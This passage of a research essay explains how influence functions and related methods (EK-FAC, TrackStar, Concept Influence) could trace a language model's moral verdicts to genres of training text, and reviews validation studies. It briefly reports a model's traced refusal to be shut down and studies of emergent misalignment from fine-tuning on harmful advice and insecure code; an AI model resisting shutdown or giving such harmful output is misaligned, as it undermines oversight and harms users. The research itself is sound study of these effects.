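Labelling by passage solves the problem of quotations, since the quotation from Exodus would count as scripture and the practical advice as forum text. It also suits influence functions, because the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the document's score can be divided among its passages. But the model learned to predict the Exodus quotation after a question about a brother and a house, so it may have learned more about how people on forums use scripture than about scripture itself. Short passages are also harder to classify, since "he should have kept his word" could come from any strand.

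Another approach is to give a document several labels. The HPLT classifier, which sorts web pages by register, gave 23.6% of English documents more than one label and 2.5% none. Linguists call the mixed ones hybrids, and *Beyond the English Web* (2021), an earlier study of web registers, groups them into a class of their own. For attribution, each document *i* can have a weight *w* for each strand *k*, with the weights adding up to 1. A strand's total influence is then

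*I*(*k*) = Σᵢ *w*(*i*, *k*) × *I*(*i*)

where *I*(*i*) is the document's influence on the gap between the two verdicts. If the forum reply has an influence of +0.004 and weights of 0.7 for advice forums and 0.3 for scripture, the forums receive +0.0028 and scripture +0.0012.

The weights are hard to interpret, however. A classifier's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 may mean that the page is a mixture, or that it belongs to one category and the classifier is unsure which. Splitting the influence also assumes that a hybrid acts like the average of its parts. *Register Always Matters* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It reports that models trained on text combining instructions with information could score better on benchmarks than models trained on either register alone. Benchmark scores are not moral verdicts, but common combinations such as "forum post quoting scripture" probably deserve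 their own category, at least until someone shows that they act like the average of their parts.

A reasonable compromise is to label every document in the corpus as a whole, and to label individual passages only in the documents with the highest influence scores and in a random sample of the others. The random sample is needed for comparison, because a high rate of biblical quotation in the influential documents might only reflect a high rate across the corpus. The people labelling should not see the influence scores.

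### How label errors blur the strands

Suppose the average scripture document has influence *S* on the gap between the verdicts, and the average legal document has influence *L*. A fraction *e* of the documents labelled scripture are really law, and a fraction *f* of those labelled law are really scripture. If the errors are unrelated to influence, the measured averages are (1 − *e*)*S* + *eL* and (1 − *f*)*L* + *fS*, and the difference between them is

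(1 − *e* − *f*)(*S* − *L*).

With 10% errors in each group, the study would measure 80% of the true difference between strands. With 30%, it would measure only 40%, which could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

Classifier errors distort the rarest strands most. Suppose 300 of every 100,000 documents are academic philosophy, and a classifier identifies 90% of them but also labels 1% of everything else as philosophy. It would label 270 documents correctly and 997 wrongly. Nearly four-fifths of the "philosophy" would be something else, and the measured difference between philosophy and the rest would shrink to about a fifth of its true size. The classifier would be nearly useless for this strand despite being about 99% accurate overall. For philosophy, a small collection from a known source such as PhilPapers may be better than a large one from a classifier.

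Errors that depend on style are more dangerous because they can create a false difference. A classifier that relies on words like "thy" and "covenant" would label Victorian novels as scripture. If devotional style alone pushes a verdict towards "wrong", those novels would strengthen the apparent effect of scripture. The researcher can estimate both kinds of error by having people read a random sample from each category, including the remainder, and checking whether the mislabelled documents share a style.

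### The closest completed study

Tanise Ceron and colleagues carried out most of these steps for political leaning in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, first released in September 2025 and since revised. They drew uniform random samples from six datasets, usually 200,000 documents each but 500,000 from the largest. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When the two disagreed about the direction, the researchers used one model's label.

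Uniform sampling works for politics, because about 5% of pretraining documents took a political side. It would also work for law, but not for philosophy. PhilPapers supplies only 33,990 of the Pile's 211 million documents, so a uniform sample of 200,000 would contain about 32 of them. A study of moral strands would have to sample the rare strands separately and at a higher rate.

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 news articles that people had already rated. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may undercount left-leaning documents. They also had two people annotate 200 documents from a training corpus, recording whether each document supported or opposed eight broad policies. Agreement between the annotators had a mean kappa of 0.655, ranging from 0.887 for environmental protection to 0.483 for restrictive financial policy.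 The classifier did much better on the documents from this set with a clear leaning than on the news articles, but that test contained no neutral documents, so it can't show how often the classifier mistakes a neutral web page for a political one. If it mislabelled 1% of neutral pages this way, mistakes would make up about a sixth of the documents labelled political in the largest dataset.

Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The lowest ratio was in text from a late stage of pretraining, and the highest was in examples for supervised fine-tuning. As a check, the researchers labelled documents by web address, using 94 American news outlets. In RefinedWeb, one of the pretraining corpora, the ratio of documents from left-leaning outlets to those from right-leaning outlets was about 6 to 1, while the classifier's ratio was 2.3 to 1. The two methods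 count different things, since the outlets account for less than 2% of the corpus and an address label gives every article its outlet's majority leaning. An address-based count of moral strands could be distorted in the same way.

The researchers then compared the stances in the data with those of models trained on it. They asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements, with 2,160 answers per statement across different wordings and repeated runs. The correlation of 0.88 between data and models is an average over seven model-dataset pairings. The uncertainty is wide because there are only eight policies. For Falcon2, trained on RefinedWeb, the correlation was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, trained on the Pile, it was 0.66, and the interval included zero.

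The similarity between training corpora is another reason not to read the correlation as causal. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997 across the eight policies, so Falcon2's stances must correlate with the Pile's at 0.83 or more, even though its developers did not train it on the Pile. That is higher than the figure for Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, although Pythia also gave many invalid answers. Because Falcon2's stances correlate just as strongly with a corpus it wasn't trained on, the correlation can't show which text produced them. The model and the corpus might both reflect opinions that are common across the English-language web. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal".

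### Traditions or genres

The four strands are genres, and each of MacIntyre's traditions can appear in more than one of them. Philosophy journals publish defenders of Locke, Kant and Aquinas. The scripture strand contains texts from religions that disagree with one another and from denominations that disagree about the same verse. A bishop and a judge may both argue from natural law, while two judges in the same case may disagree because one argues from individual rights and the other from public welfare. If devotional text pushed the verdict on the house towards "wrong" and legal text pushed it towards "permissible", this would show that the model's verdicts depend on genre, but not whether they also depend on rival moral premises.

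A second, independent label for the kind of argument would help to show whether a passage's moral tradition or its genre has more influence on the model's verdict. The categories might include divine command, natural law, rights, duties and consequences. If natural-law passages shift the verdict the same way in newsletters, journals and court opinions, the tradition probably matters more. If newsletters shift it the same way whatever kind of argument they make, the genre matters more.

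Annotators would struggle to agree on these labels. The political annotators reached only moderate agreement about support for fairly concrete policies, and most writers don't name the moral theory behind what they say. It would probably be more practical to apply genre labels to the whole corpus, and argument labels only to a few thousand influential passages and a random comparison sample. Annotators would also need the option "no argument", because much moral writing, especially on forums, gives a verdict without reasons.

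## Scoring each document's influence on a verdict

Once the documents have strand labels, each one needs an influence score for the verdict margin. Researchers could measure a document's effect by retraining the model without it, but doing this for every document is impractical because a pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of them. An influence function estimates these effects from one trained model. Frank Hampel introduced the method to statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

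### From extra weight to a changed margin

Training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the *N* documents in the corpus:

*J*(θ) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Suppose we give one document *s* a small extra weight ε. Training then minimises *J*(θ) + ε ℓₛ(θ), and we write its solution as θ(ε). Setting ε to 1/*N* amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/*N* amounts to removing it.

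At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with one entry per parameter, this means

∇*J*(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₛ(θ(ε)) = 0

This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0, the chain rule gives

*H* (dθ/dε) + *g* = 0

Here *g* is the gradient of the document's loss at the trained parameters, and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

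dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹*g*

The vector −*g* points in the direction that reduces the document's loss fastest. Multiplying it by *H*⁻¹ shrinks the parameter change in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, and allows a larger change in other directions.

The last step goes from parameters to the verdict. Let *q* be the gradient of the verdict margin *m*. By the chain rule again, the document's influence on the margin is

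*I*(*s*) = dm/dε = −*q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

where *q*ᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A positive score means that giving the document more weight moves the verdict towards "wrong", and a negative score means that it moves the verdict towards "permissible". Removing the document has the opposite effect. The score is a rate per unit of added weight, so one extra copy changes the margin by about *I*(*s*)/*N*.

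Other papers use different sign conventions. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) reduce a document's weight where this derivation increases it, and Dai and colleagues' formula gives the effect of removing a sentence. The sign also flips if a study traces the loss on an answer instead of its log-probability. Anyone combining code from different projects can check the signs by first testing it on a document with an obvious effect.

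### An example with two parameters

In a toy example, the model has two parameters. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the average loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The margin under wording A of the house case has gradient *q* = (2, 1), and a document has gradient *g* = (−1, 2).

To fit the document better, training would raise the first parameter and lower the second. Dividing each entry of *g* by the matching curvature and reversing the sign gives a shift of (0.25, −2). The first parameter barely moves because the rest of the corpus resists the change. The influence on the margin is therefore

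2 × 0.25 + 1 × (−2) = −1.5

per unit of added weight. Extra weight on this document makes the model more likely to answer "permissible". In a corpus of 1,000 documents, a second copy would lower the margin by about 0.0015.

Ignoring the Hessian would give a shift of (1, −2) and an influence of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the document would seem irrelevant. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in a simple image classifier for which both versions could be computed accurately. The ranking of training examples from the inverse Hessian was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a single gradient step.

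The same calculation works for the gap between two verdicts. Suppose that the margin under wording B has gradient (2, 0). The document's influence on that margin is 2 × 0.25 + 0 × (−2) = +0.5, so its influence on the gap, *m*(A) − *m*(B), is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2. Subtracting the margin gradients first gives the same answer, because (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), and the shift of (0.25, −2) changes a quantity with that gradient by −2. In general,

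*I*(gap) = −(*q*(A) − *q*(B))ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

This document moves A towards "permissible" and B towards "wrong", so it makes the two answers more alike. It would rank near the bottom of a list of documents ordered by how much they contribute to the contradiction. For the crossed gap, which uses all four wordings, the researcher averages the gradients for A and D and subtracts the average for B and C.

The choice of what to trace can matter as much as the Hessian. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions after corrupting some of the training answers and some of the explanations. They scored the training examples with four attribution methods and measured how well each ranking separated corrupted examples from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For corrupted answers, tracing the answer token or its margin scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while tracing the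 explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for corrupted explanations. With the simplest method, tracing the explanation scored 0.596 and tracing the answer margin scored 0.242. Tracing the verdict margin may therefore identify the documents that made the model answer "wrong" but miss those that led it to justify that answer by appealing to a promise, so a study of justifications would have to trace the justifications separately.

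### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Large neural networks usually satisfy neither assumption. Many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, at a point where the curvature may be negative in some directions, and the formula would move the parameters the wrong way along those directions.

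The usual fix is to replace *H* with *G* + λ*I*. The matrix *G*, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values, and its curvature is never negative. The damping term λ adds a little curvature in every direction, which also changes the scores. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature. In the two-parameter example, λ would then be 0.25, and the influence on *m*(A) would shrink from −1.5 to about −1.13. As λ grows, the ranking of documents approaches the one that ignores the Hessian.

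Bae and colleagues tested what this repaired formula estimates. They trained several small image classifiers, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the change under three procedures. The first retrained the network from its original starting point, the second continued training from the finished parameters, and the third computed the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF starts from the finished network and changes how well it fits the chosen example, while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its parameters.

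The table gives the correlations between the predicted and actual changes for networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, so the individual correlations with retraining are imprecise, but overall the formula clearly predicts the PBRF well and retraining badly. It predicted retraining well for logistic regression, a simpler model that satisfies the assumptions of the derivation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, rather than an approximation to the original quantity.

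Some of the disagreement with retraining arises when developers stopped training the model early. Continuing without one document then changes the model partly because it trains for longer, which isn't a fault of the formula. Bae and colleagues regard this effect as a nuisance, and it was the largest source of disagreement in a small language model.

The difference still matters for the inheritance conjecture, which concerns what the model would have learned from another corpus. An influence score instead estimates how the finished model would change if a document were given slightly more weight. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training. For example, early exposure to scripture might teach a model to associate talk of parents and vows with condemnation. By the end of training, the model might predict such passages so well that another copy would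 hardly change its parameters. The passages would then have low scores even though the verdict depended on them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a document did not contribute. A high score is better evidence that the verdict is sensitive to text of that kind, but only retraining can show whether the model would have reached the same verdict without it.

### Making the Hessian manageable

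The full Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible with a three-step approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

1. It treats each layer of the model separately and ignores curvature that links one layer to another.
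2. Within a layer, it uses the fact that the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. Treating these two as independent replaces one enormous matrix with two small ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million between them.
3. It uses the small matrices to find a set of axes along which the curvature is roughly independent. It then measures the curvature along each axis directly, instead of relying on the independence assumption for those values.

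The rest of the calculation resembles the two-parameter example. The program expresses the margin gradient along the new axes, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus λ, and converts the result back to the original axes. It does this once per verdict, then multiplies the result by each document's gradient.

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF better than multiplying the raw gradients did, and about as well as an older method, which took far longer when there were several outputs to trace. The documents that scored highest with the raw gradients had no noticeable connection to the text being traced.

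EK-FAC is still used, for example on fine-tuning data in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). Other recent work leaves out the Hessian to save computation. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) scores examples by the cosine similarity between gradients, which measures how closely their directions match. That score would be zero for the document in the two-parameter example.

Grosse and colleagues applied the approximation only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately. They held the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, fixed. A document that taught the model to connect a promise at the start of a story with a sale at the end might therefore receive too low a score.

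Scoring also requires a gradient for every candidate document. One shortcut Grosse and colleagues tried was to score only the 10,000 sequences that a keyword search found to overlap most with the text being traced. This would be a serious mistake for verdict pairs, because the search would return mostly devotional text for wording A and mostly legal text for wording B. The study would then appear to have found two separate sources before it had computed any influence scores. Grosse and colleagues warn that different results for two outputs could come from the search alone.

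Their other shortcut compresses the traced gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then scores each document in an unfiltered sample of the corpus against all of those gradients in a single pass. This suits a study of verdicts much better, because all the wordings and paraphrases can share the same candidate documents.

### How concentrated influence is

Grosse and colleagues used these methods to trace answers ranging from the name of the first American president to an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For the outputs they tested from a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of training sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence. The measure is crude because it ignores negative influence, but it shows that some sequences influence an output much more than others.

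Even so, no small group of documents accounted for an answer. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of a sequence in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight outputs they plotted had a sequence with a score above 1. They concluded that these answers came from the combined effect of many sequences.

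If moral verdicts follow the same pattern, a list of the ten most influential documents could be misleading. In the house example, the gap between the verdicts is 2.49, so an influence of 0.1 would be only 4% of the gap. The top ten might all be sermons while thousands of legal documents with smaller scores had a larger combined effect. But a small random sample could easily miss the few very high-scoring documents in a strand.

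### How influence changes with model size

For larger models, the most influential text was related to the answer more abstractly. When Grosse and colleagues traced the refusal to be shut down, the top 20 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert.

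A study of verdicts on a small model might therefore find little beyond matching vocabulary, even if a larger model had learned something closer to a moral tradition. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence in larger models depended less on style, and even on language. Register may therefore be less of a problem in larger models, though they did not test moral verdicts.

Their method can also divide a score among a model's layers. The middle layers tended to respond to more abstract similarities, and the first and last layers to similarities closer to the wording. If sermons influenced the verdict on the house mainly through the first and last layers, their vocabulary might explain the influence, but this would be only a hint because the pattern is a general tendency.

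A document's score can be divided among its passages, but each token's gradient also depends on the surrounding text. A high score on a quotation therefore doesn't show what deleting the quotation would do.

Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When they reversed the order, the influence fell to nearly zero. A text that describes a broken promise and then condemns it might therefore score much higher than one that opens with the condemnation. If legal documents tend to begin with their conclusions and stories tend to end with them, the difference in scores between these strands would partly reflect the order of the text. Researchers could test this by rewriting some influential documents in the opposite order and scoring them again.

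All of these results concern pretrained models, although many of the answers came from a conversational assistant that had gone through post-training. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the scores as showing which texts made the model able to give a response before post-training. The scores do not show why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. In a study of moral verdicts, they could help explain how a model learned to give both answers about the house, but could not show whether post-training made one of them more likely.

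### TrackStar

Compressing the traced gradients works well when researchers know all their questions in advance. For new questions, they would have to compute the document gradients again. TrackStar, the method introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compresses the document gradients instead and saves them for later use. Its developers at Google DeepMind applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus. For each document, and for each answer it traces, TrackStar does the following:

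1. It computes the gradient of the loss for all parameters except those that represent individual tokens.
2. It divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the training program has already recorded. This optimizer correction prevents a few parameters with habitually large gradients from dominating the score, and it serves as a rough Hessian that ignores interactions between parameters.
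3. It multiplies the result by a random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.
4. It applies a second Hessian estimate to the compressed gradients. This estimate mixes statistics from the training documents with statistics from the questions being traced, which reduces the weight of anything the questions share, such as their format.
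5. It scales the gradient to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two vectors, so it measures how closely they point in the same direction. To test the parts of the method, the developers trained the model for one extra step on each of the highest-ranked documents. Without scaling the vectors to length 1 or using the mixed Hessian estimate, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 0.04 percentage points. Scaling brought the increase to 1.95 points, and adding the mixed Hessian estimate brought it to 2.11. Long documents tend to have large gradients, so without scaling the method often returned long, irrelevant passages. A study that compared lengthy court opinions with short forum replies would face the same problem.

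Scaling also removes information needed to study strands. If one document has gradient (−1, 2) and another has (−2, 4), the second has twice the influence per unit of added weight, but TrackStar gives both the same score. Its scores are suitable for ranking documents, but adding them up would not give the total influence of a strand. The researcher should save the original length of each gradient so that the scaling can be undone. To measure the gap between verdicts A and B, it is safer to subtract their gradients first and then scale the result, because scaling them separately changes how much each one counts.

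The mixed Hessian estimate might also suppress part of the effect under study. The component shared by a set of factual questions is mostly their format, but verdict pairs also share the contrast between "wrong" and "permissible". One precaution would be to estimate the shared component from non-moral questions with the same layout and answer labels, such as whether a described act is "common" or "rare".

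### Tracing a direction inside the model

All of these methods trace particular words, and their scores can reflect incidental details of the text. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The training data that an ordinary influence function identified as influential fell into topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food, which had little to do with the harmful advice.

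Their alternative traces a direction in the model's internal activity. At any layer, the model represents a text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept, for example by comparing average activations on text that does and does not express it. If *v* is the direction and *a*(*x*) is the activation for a text *x*, then *v*ᵀ*a*(*x*) measures how strongly the concept is present. Concept Influence uses the gradient of this quantity in place of the margin gradient. With the sign convention used above, the formula is

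*I*ᵥ(*s*) = −∇(*v*ᵀ*a*(*x*))ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the models, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were.

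Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the harmful behaviour, and removing those chosen by Concept Influence worked better than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples often produced a more harmful model than training on everything. For the insecure code dataset, the model's "evil" score was about 1% after training on all the examples and about 10% after training on the selected ones. Because these results come from retraining, they are good evidence that the scores identified examples that mattered. However, the datasets were small and artificial, and the results concern fine-tuning, where each example has far more effect than a single document in pretraining.

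Kowal and colleagues also derived faster versions by simplifying the formula. The simplest, Vector Filter, drops the Hessian and all the gradients and measures only how strongly each training example activates the direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, about 20 times faster than an ordinary influence function (1,161 seconds) or full Concept Influence (1,170 seconds). The true difference is larger, because these times exclude estimating the inverse Hessian.

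They then tried the methods on a real collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score with an "evil" score of 0.8. Full Concept Influence takes more compute than Vector Filter but did not beat it here, and for the smallest selections it did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though within the margin of error. Vector Filter was less reliable when the training data looked very different from the behaviour being traced. On the mathematics dataset, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

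A researcher could look for a "morally wrong" direction by comparing the model's activations on acts it condemns with those on acts it permits. The examples should come from every register, or the direction might mainly represent sermon-like prose. They should also avoid telltale words, since the features that Liga and colleagues examined responded mostly to the word "morally". The researcher would then measure how strongly the direction is active just before the model answers under wordings A and B, and trace that activity to training documents. This could find documents that encourage condemnation without using the word "wrong", and it would work for long answers as well as one-word verdicts.

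The researcher would first have to show that the direction affects the verdict, because a model might represent the sale as something many people condemn and still answer "permissible". Adding the direction to the model's activity should raise the verdict margin, and removing it should lower it. If neither happens, the method would be tracing a concept that the model represents but does not use to reach its verdict.

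Even a direction that passes this test would miss much of what the inheritance conjecture is about. A sermon on vows and a legal handbook on broken promises could both strengthen "morally wrong" for different reasons, and a single direction would combine them. It might also miss the considerations behind "permissible" entirely. For example, a text on property rights could change the verdict by making ownership more prominent, without weakening the model's association of promise-breaking with wrongdoing. Separate directions for ownership, promises and duties to parents would capture more of this, but the researcher would have to choose in advance which moral ideas the study could find.

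Vector Filter is an especially poor substitute here because it only measures how strongly a document expresses an idea. It would give high scores to condemnations of wrongdoing whether or not they had changed the model's verdict. A researcher could use it to select documents for closer study, as long as they also scored a random sample of the rest with a gradient-based method.

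## Testing whether the scores find the right documents

A reader who knows which answer a method was tracing can usually think of a reason why its top-ranked documents belong there. If sermons on vows came first for the verdict on the house, they would seem to confirm the inheritance conjecture, but newspaper stories about disputed wills would look just as sensible. Two examples from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* show that this sense of fit is weak evidence that the method found the right documents. TrackStar's top passage for the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which looks like a meaningful link between orchestras named after cities. The same method's top passage for the statement that Cadillac began in Detroit was an announcement for a podcast about comics,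 which looks like noise.

To find out whether a method works, researchers need cases in which they already know which documents taught the model its answer.

### Removing a pattern and searching for it

Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases by controlling what their models could learn. They trained models of the GPT-2 type, an older and much smaller design than current systems, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts in three steps:

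1. They found the sentences that contained a pattern and set them aside. For a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they set aside every sentence that named both entities, and sentences that named only one if that one was fairly rare.
2. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the missing sentences had probably made the difference.
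3. They scored about 5 million sentences for their influence on each remaining answer, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern or fact.

The second step worked for most of the grammatical patterns. In the largest model, for example, removing sentences with words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% that guessing gives.

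The table shows the share of the top ten documents that came from the right group, for the best attribution method in each case. It also compares the scores with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query.

| Pattern or fact | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | up to 86% | lower |
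| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | Warsaw, capital of Poland | 35% | lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Paris, capital of France | 26% | lower |

BM25 probably did so well on reflexive pronouns because the correct and incorrect sentences differ in only one word. Subtracting one sentence's search scores from the other's leaves a search for "himself", which finds sentences with "himself" every time. A word search could succeed in the same way on moral verdicts by matching their register, so a study has to show that its influence scores do something a word search cannot.

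The results for facts are more worrying. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. A researcher who uses this scaling to stop long court opinions from dominating the results may therefore favour one-line forum replies.

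These results come from small models and a single training run per condition, so some questions may have passed the second step by chance. The study also compared three ways of approximating the Hessian. K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, was the most consistent, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and similarity between uncorrected gradients was the weakest throughout.

The scores can be right even when the share in the table is low. Many of the other sentences that influenced reflexive pronouns were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Dai and colleagues tested whether such indirect evidence matters. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside every sentence that their filter recognised as a direct example, then trained new models without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining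 sentences. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The extra loss appeared for every pattern in all five of their models. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 did less damage.

Before this exclusion, direct examples made up at most 34.1% of the top 60,000 sentences for any pattern, with a median of 5.7%. A test that counts only direct examples as successes will therefore underrate a good method. The test needs a second part, in which the researcher removes the highest-scoring documents, whatever they contain, and retrains the model.

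### Documents that state an answer and documents that change it

TrackStar's developers measured both kinds of success on 5,415 factual prompts. BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. It put at least one in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. BM25 also had a higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.687 compared with 0.338. This measure gives a search 1 point if the first passage stating the fact is ranked first, half a point if it is ranked second, a third of a point if it is ranked third, and so on, then averages the points over all searches.

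The order reversed in a test that trained the model for one extra step on each passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points, more than the 0.52 points for sentences annotated as stating the fact.

This supports influence scores as a guide to what changes a model, but the measure is favourable to them because one extra training step on one document is close to what an influence score estimates. Neither the measure nor the score shows whether the model originally learned the answer from that passage.

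Some of TrackStar's passages supported the fact without stating it. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage stated only that he was born in Amsterdam. Others only made the answer more familiar, and 62% of all top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. For moral verdicts, the equivalent would be a passage that only makes the word "wrong" more likely. Tracing the gap between two wordings removes much of that effect.

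Moral verdicts may also resemble procedures more than facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared facts with procedures in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents for their influence on 40 factual answers and 40 worked solutions to simple mathematics problems. The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. They almost never included the answers to the mathematics problems, even when those answers appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

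The documents that most influenced the model's mathematics answers often demonstrated a method, such as code for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others, whereas each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents. Relative to how much the model had to write, individual documents also had less influence on the mathematics answers than on the factual ones.

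If a model's verdict on the sale of the house comes from a general tendency to condemn broken promises, the influential documents need not mention houses or mothers, but they should have similar influence on its verdicts about an unpaid debt or a missed wedding. A researcher can check this by correlating the documents' scores across several promise cases. Including some non-moral questions in the same layout would show how much of the correlation comes from format. A high correlation would suggest a shared way of judging. It would also mean that searching the top documents for the verdict itself is the wrong test.

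### Harmful advice and rewritten answers

Two studies from September 2026 tested influence scores on behaviour closer to moral advice. Both concern fine-tuning, where researchers can feasibly retrain a model many times.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful answers to about 45% of a set of unrelated questions, as rated by another language model. The researchers also removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and repeated the training 12 times for each way.

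| Examples removed | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% that a safety classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

Removing the 20% that the classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the influence scores captured something about the examples that their apparent harmfulness did not. When the researchers sorted the examples by score and trained a separate model on each tenth, the tenths with higher scores tended to produce more harmful models across the whole range.

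The effects are still modest. The most influential fifth of the examples accounted for only about five percentage points, and training on the rest alone still produced a harmful model. The researchers also could not find a convincing reason why some examples mattered more. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to score higher, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence.

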